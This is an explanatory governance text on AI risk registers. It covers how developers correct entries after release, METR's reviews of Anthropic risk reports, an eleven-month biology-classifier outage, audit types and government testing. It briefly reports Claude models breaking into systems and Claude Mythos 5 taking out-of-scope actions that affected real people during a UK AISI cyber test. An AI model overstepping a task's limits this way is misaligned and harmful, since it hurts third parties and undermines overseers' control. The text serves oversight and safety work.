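Developers have a reasonable motive for keeping the full register private, because the evidence for CYB-03 would show an attacker which safeguards had the weakest support. That evidence would also help anyone suing the company after an accident, but this is a worse reason for secrecy. A developer could publish the identifiers, scenarios, ratings, ranges, acceptance decisions and expiry dates, and leave out safeguard details. Outsiders could then see when a rating changed and whether the developer had let an acceptance expire while the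 model stayed on sale.

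## Correcting and auditing the record after release

A register entry records what the developer believed when it accepted a risk. After release, users find new attacks, staff find mistakes in old tests, and safeguards sometimes stop working without anyone noticing. The developer then has to correct the entry, and people who didn't write it need a way to check the correction.

### Events that should reopen an entry

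An expiry date deals with slow changes. These events can't wait for it:

| Event | What may be wrong in the entry | What to find out first |
|---|---|---|
| Incident, such as a model attacking a real system | The scenario, and the estimate of how the model behaves | Whether the same thing happened earlier and nobody noticed |
| New jailbreak | The chance that an attacker gets past the safeguards | Which products it works on, and how long people have known about it |
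| Safeguard outage | The residual rating for the whole period of the outage | When the outage began and which traffic it affected |
| Faulty test | Every finding that relied on the test | Whether the fault made the model look safer |
| Better elicitation | The capability finding, for older models too | How much each model still in service gains from the new method |
| Wider access | The number of possible attackers | Whether the new users get the same safeguards |

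An incident during another organisation's tests counts too. When UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a cyber challenge with its safeguards off, the model took actions in nine of 43 runs that went beyond the scope of the test and affected real people and organisations. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examines all nine transcripts to learn about the model. UK AISI has also cut off the test network's internet access, which makes a repeat there much less likely but doesn't show how the model would behave elsewhere.

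Some reports don't require a new decision. For example, a jailbreak that only produces rude jokes has no bearing on the risk of an attack on a water utility. The owner of the entry should still record why an event doesn't matter, because a later event may change that judgement.

### From discovery to notice

Suppose that an engineer discovers the scoring fault in CY-4, the invented cyber suite, on 20 April, and that it hid 18 successful attacks by M-2.1. The developer of this invented model could respond in seven steps:

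1. **Record the discovery.** The engineer enters two dates, when somebody found the fault and when it began. The second date determines which decisions need another look.
2. **Limit the harm.** If a safeguard is off, staff turn it back on or close that route before they investigate further. A scoring fault exposes nobody directly, so the team can move on.
3. **Find the affected releases.** The query of the register's link table returns four decisions. The one on internal use concerns a different risk, so the owner of that entry has to reopen it as well.
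4. **Correct the evidence.** The team marks the stored transcripts again with repaired code. M-2.1's score rises from 52 to 61 per cent, which is above the alert threshold of 60.
5. **Revise the rating.** The capability finding stays at "cannot be ruled out", because the specialists who tested M-2.1 on a copy of a utility's network didn't use the faulty code. But the team now thinks the model's help would turn a failed attack into a successful one half as often again as it had assumed. The mean estimate goes from about 1 in 1,300 a year to about 1 in 900, and the rating from "moderate" to "high".
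6. **Decide again.** The board's risk committee had accepted a moderate risk, so its acceptance no longer applies. It can accept the higher risk, narrow the public version or withdraw it. If it tightens the classifier, the team has to repeat the safeguard tests.
7. **Tell people.** The developer informs vetted customers, any outside reviewer who relied on the old score, and regulators where the law requires it. It also corrects the system card.

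The developer should keep the old rating next to the new one and say which kind of change it has made. By 20 April, the developer had learned that M-2.1's February rating was too low, but the model had not become more dangerous. A register that showed only the latest rating would make this correction look like a new danger and hide how often the developer's first estimates are wrong.

When METR reviewed what Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report said about automated research, it noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in its staff survey as a negative answer. Only 16 people took part, so one answer was about 6 per cent of the sample. When Anthropic prepared changes to the report, METR wrote an updated review to match. It published both versions of the review and recommended the original, which covers the report as METR first received it.

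The first search for affected cases may also be incomplete. In August, after disclosing three break-ins by Claude models, Anthropic found a fourth. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that staff found the transcripts, which their earlier search had missed, while gathering material to share with METR. The break-in happened in January and involved an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, one of the models covered by the February Risk Report. When Anthropic published that report, its logs already contained unread evidence of the break-in. Gathering records for outside reviewers can help a company find missed cases even before the reviewers read anything.

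### Eleven months without a classifier

The August 2026 Risk Report disclosed a much larger safeguard outage. Anthropic uses classifiers to stop its models from helping anyone build a biological weapon, and it first deployed models with these safeguards in May 2025. The Next Web reports that, until April 2026, the classifiers did not run on any traffic through the company's human feedback platforms, where contractors talk to models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access to the models through these platforms, and they generated around 133 million exchanges.

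The cause was a setting meant only for internal use. It switched off the classifiers' logging as well as their blocking, so Anthropic's ordinary review of flagged traffic could not have revealed the outage because there were no flags to review. To find the outage, somebody had to notice that the setting was wrong or go back to the raw transcripts.

Outside vendors vetted the contractors. Anthropic says many vendors could not have screened out even people seeking known types of weapon, and that before April 2026 such a person could probably have got a job with one of these vendors. Most contractors could hold open-ended conversations with the models, which helps an attacker far more than rating a fixed set of answers.

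Anthropic then had Claude Sonnet 5 read every message people sent during the period. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate red-teaming. This is fairly good evidence against widespread misuse, but weaker evidence that nobody misused the models at all. A careful person could have split a request into parts that each looked like ordinary biology, and Anthropic thought an attacker could have gotten a red-teaming job.

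ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary for security specialists, notes that Anthropic also retroactively raised its earlier rating for known chemical and biological weapons, though not above "low". That was the right kind of correction, because in February the company had given itself credit for a safeguard that one large group of users never encountered.

A register can list a safeguard as "biology classifier: on" and be accurate for the public product while 50,000 people use the same model without it. To avoid this, the developer should give each *deployment route*, meaning each way that people can reach the model, its own row. For the invented M-2.1, the rows might look like this:

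| Route | People with access | Cyber classifier | Flags logged | Last planted request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Public app and API | 2 million | Blocks | Yes | Blocked on 2 March |
| Vetted customers | 300 | Flags without blocking | Yes | Flagged on 2 March |
| Staff | 900 | Flags without blocking | Yes | Flagged on 2 March |
| Contractors who rate answers | 4,000 | Assumed to block | Assumed | None |

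The last row would have prompted somebody to look. But the table does little good if staff fill it in from memory, because someone who believed the classifier covered everything would write "blocks" in all four rows. The last column is therefore for planted requests, which are harmless messages written to trigger the classifier. Sending one through every route each week would take a few minutes.

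The developer can also treat a lack of classifier flags as a warning. If a classifier normally flags only one exchange in ten million, 133 million exchanges should produce about 13 flags. The chance of seeing none would be roughly 1 in 600,000, assuming the exchanges were independent. An alarm for any busy route that produced no flags for a month would probably have shortened Anthropic's outage from eleven months to one or two.

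### METR's reviews of the August Risk Report

METR reviewed two parts of the August report, and it had much better access for one of them than for the other. The terms of its more recent arrangement with Anthropic differ again:

| Work | What METR could use | Anthropic's control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| Misalignment review, 20 October | Only the internal version of the Risk Report | Could veto the review or redact any part of it |
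| Automated-research review, 5 November | A private version of the report, internal data and interviews with staff | Could redact any non-public information; METR could disclose that it had |
| Embedded team, announced 15 October | Company laptops, office space and internal tools | No veto; can require redactions in set categories |

In the misalignment review, METR could test whether Anthropic's argument was coherent but had no independent way to check the facts behind it. After Anthropic commented on a draft, Jurkovic and colleagues made small changes, mostly to wording, and kept all their conclusions. If a company can veto publication, a published review is less informative even when the veto goes unused, because readers would not learn of a review that the company had suppressed.

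On automated research, METR agreed that the risk was low but thought the models might already have crossed the early-warning threshold. The disagreement depended on a small difference between two numbers. Anthropic looks for a sustained doubling in its pace of progress, and it wrote in its public report that AI was making research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2".

Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the private version expressed less certainty. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two. The company thought this was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that the overall speed-up might plausibly have passed two. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied a speed-up of 1.97, and it suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". That suggestion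 is sound, because an estimate of 1.97 with a wide margin of error is almost as compatible with a speed-up above two as with one below it.

METR published a second document on the same day about Anthropic's position in October. From 12 August to 29 October, METR had access to benchmark scores for unreleased models, internal training metrics and researchers who could explain them. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a factor of 1.3 or 3 would not have surprised them.

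The published part of the case is based on AECI, Anthropic's composite of many benchmarks. Since October 2025, AECI scores had risen about 1.9 times as fast as before, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8 that covers only the uncertainty in each model's score. When METR varied the assumed distribution of task difficulty, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of the versions fitted the data about equally well.

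METR also had to judge how much of the speed-up came from AI, and its subjective estimate for October was about 80 per cent. Anthropic's staff did not agree on a figure. In informal polls, their average estimate was that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work, which shows that personal productivity is a poor guide to the whole company's progress.

Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not claim to speak for it, went further, saying that Anthropic appears to have already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*). The evidence is inconclusive, partly because nobody has said how precisely the company must measure a doubling. Under the three-outcome rule for release decisions, the finding would be "cannot be ruled out".

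Readers can't check much of this reasoning. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR could list the important evidence it was unable to discuss, but could not show it. Brinsa reports that Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer, acknowledged that the redactions made the work harder to check.

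Anthropic's reason is serious, since a public recipe for faster AI research could increase the risk under review. But the company also benefits commercially from the secrecy, and an outsider can't separate the two motives. The terms for the embedded team are somewhat better. *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, quotes Anthropic as limiting redactions to narrow categories such as customer data, legally privileged material and details of model architecture. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

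### Four kinds of check

People often use "audit" for any outside look at a company, but the word covers several jobs that need different access:

| Check | What it can establish | What the checker needs to see | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| External judgement of risk | Whether the rating is reasonable | The full argument, the data behind it and staff who can explain them | Whether the company overlooked something in its own records |
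| Internal audit | Whether controls work as management believes | Live systems, logs and staff, with a direct line to the board | Whether outsiders should trust the result |
| Check of procedural compliance | Whether the company followed its own rules and the law | The rules in force at the time, with dated approvals and test records | Whether the rules are strict enough |
| Independent rerun | Whether a second team gets the same score | The same snapshot, suite, tools and settings | Whether the test measures the danger |

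METR judged the risk as an outside party in its reviews of the August report, but it neither requested nor received access to try the unreleased models. It could therefore assess the conclusions Anthropic drew from its scores, but not whether rerunning the tests would reproduce those scores. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports a similar concern from Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, who said that repeatable tests and the evaluators' expertise matter alongside access.

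Reruns are the easiest of the four to delegate if the developer has kept good run records. An outside team could repeat CY-4 on M-2.1 in a few days without seeing how the developer trained the model. But the team would need a secure environment and a version of the model with reduced safeguards, so the developer can't offer this to everyone who asks.

Two groups reviewed Anthropic's first risk report, a 2025 pilot on sabotage. An internal stress-testing team had access to the same information as the writers and wrote a critique. METR received an unredacted version and could ask questions of many parts of the company. *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, a talk about the exercise, says that both groups disputed some points but agreed that the risk was very low. Anthropic also asked both groups whether its redactions were appropriate (Anthropic, 2025).

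The stress-testing team did part of an internal auditor's job, but reviewing a report's reasoning is different from checking that the controls work. An auditor who sent planted requests through every deployment route would have found that the biology classifiers were missing, while even a careful reader of the February Risk Report would have had little reason to suspect it. In the August report, Anthropic also has Claude review the misalignment assessment. That may catch errors with little effort, but it shouldn't count as independent review because the assessment is about Claude models.

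Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Operational independence is difficult to achieve because a group whose reputation rests on deep access to frontier companies has a reason to stay on good terms with them, even if it takes no payment.

Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of verifying and auditing is premature, because companies' claims about loss of control are too vague to prove or disprove and there is no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to seize control. Cotra wants outside investigators to work more like scientists, forming their own hypotheses and publishing as much of the evidence as they can. Competitors could then copy good practices, independent scientists could join the debate,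 and readers could judge whether an evaluator was competent or just friendly to the company.

This argument is persuasive for misalignment, where METR had little more than the company's own reasoning to examine, but it applies less to safeguards. The claim that "the classifier runs on every route" is precise enough for an auditor to test in an afternoon, and it was false at Anthropic for most of a year. Developers can let someone check claims this precise before the science of misalignment matures.

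### Scoring the rules and enforcing them

Outsiders with no access to a company can assess its published rules. In 2025, SaferAI, a French non-profit, scored twelve companies' safety frameworks on 65 criteria covering how they identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. The companies scored between 8 and 35 per cent. A framework combining the best practices from all twelve would have scored 52 per cent, so most companies could have improved a good deal by adopting one another's practices.

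The scores measure what companies wrote rather than what they did, so a company could raise its score by promising a classifier on every route even if the classifier wasn't running. An overall percentage also depends on how the assessor weights the criteria, so the scores for each criterion are more useful to a developer deciding what to fix. The 2025 results are out of date for Anthropic, which rewrote its policy in February 2026 and then revised it several times.

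California's Senate Bill 53 turns some of these promises into obligations, because a large developer has to follow the framework it publishes. Anyone can check that the framework and the reports exist. Checking that the company kept to them is much harder, since the law doesn't require an independent audit. It relies on other means:

- The state's attorney general can seek a penalty of up to $1 million for a violation, including a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk.
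- Employees who report serious dangers have legal protection against retaliation.
- A developer that redacts a published document has to explain why, as far as it safely can, and keep the full version for five years.

The last rule could be the most useful after an accident, because investigators would have something to compare with the public account. All three rules work mainly after something has gone wrong or somebody has spoken up, and none would have exposed an outage that the company hadn't noticed. A dated register would make a compliance check far easier, since an investigator could see which rules applied to a decision, who approved it and which tests the approver relied on.

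### Testing by government

Most outside testing still depends on the developer's consent. In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators, but the pledge doesn't give testers a right of access. Anthropic compares its embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators station inside the largest banks. Bank examiners are more independent, though, because a bank can't choose them or decide what they may publish. Mowshowitz supports the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic, which would at least get the redacted evidence to legislators.

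Amodei's November proposal would block models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements in safety. Disclosure alone would not be enough to enforce this, because somebody would have to establish that a model had passed a threshold. Developers who ran those tests themselves would benefit from failing to draw out a model's full capabilities, so the natural course is for a government body to run the tests or appoint the testers.

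Cost is the least troubling objection because a government could run a small core of automated tests on all frontier models and reserve laboratory trials and expert campaigns for those that come near a threshold. Developers already do something similar. The trials and campaigns are expensive, and a government would struggle to hire enough specialists to repeat them for every model.

Secrecy is a more difficult problem. A government tester may know about threats that it can't share with a company, and it can see commercial secrets that the company's rivals can't, so it may publish even less than METR did. If it announced only that a model had passed, the public would have to trust two institutions instead of one. The law could require the tester to publish its methods, its finding and a description of anything it withheld, much as METR has done.

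Delay worries developers most, with some reason. METR's review of the models in use on 15 July came out on 5 November, nearly four months later. OpenAI took less than a month to go from its first warning about Astra to the public release. A government review at METR's pace would either hold up a model for months or arrive after several newer ones. Starting on an earlier snapshot would save time. A fixed deadline would too, but lawmakers would have to decide what happens if the tester misses it. Releasing the model by default would reward a developer for answering questions slowly, while making it wait would let an understaffed agency stop a release without finding anything wrong. A reasonable compromise would be to release the model with restricted access while the tester finishes, provided the developer supplied everything on time.

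Government tests can also cause harm, as UK AISI's test of Mythos 5 did. A government tester therefore needs the same isolation, monitoring and incident records that it would demand from a company, and someone else should check them.
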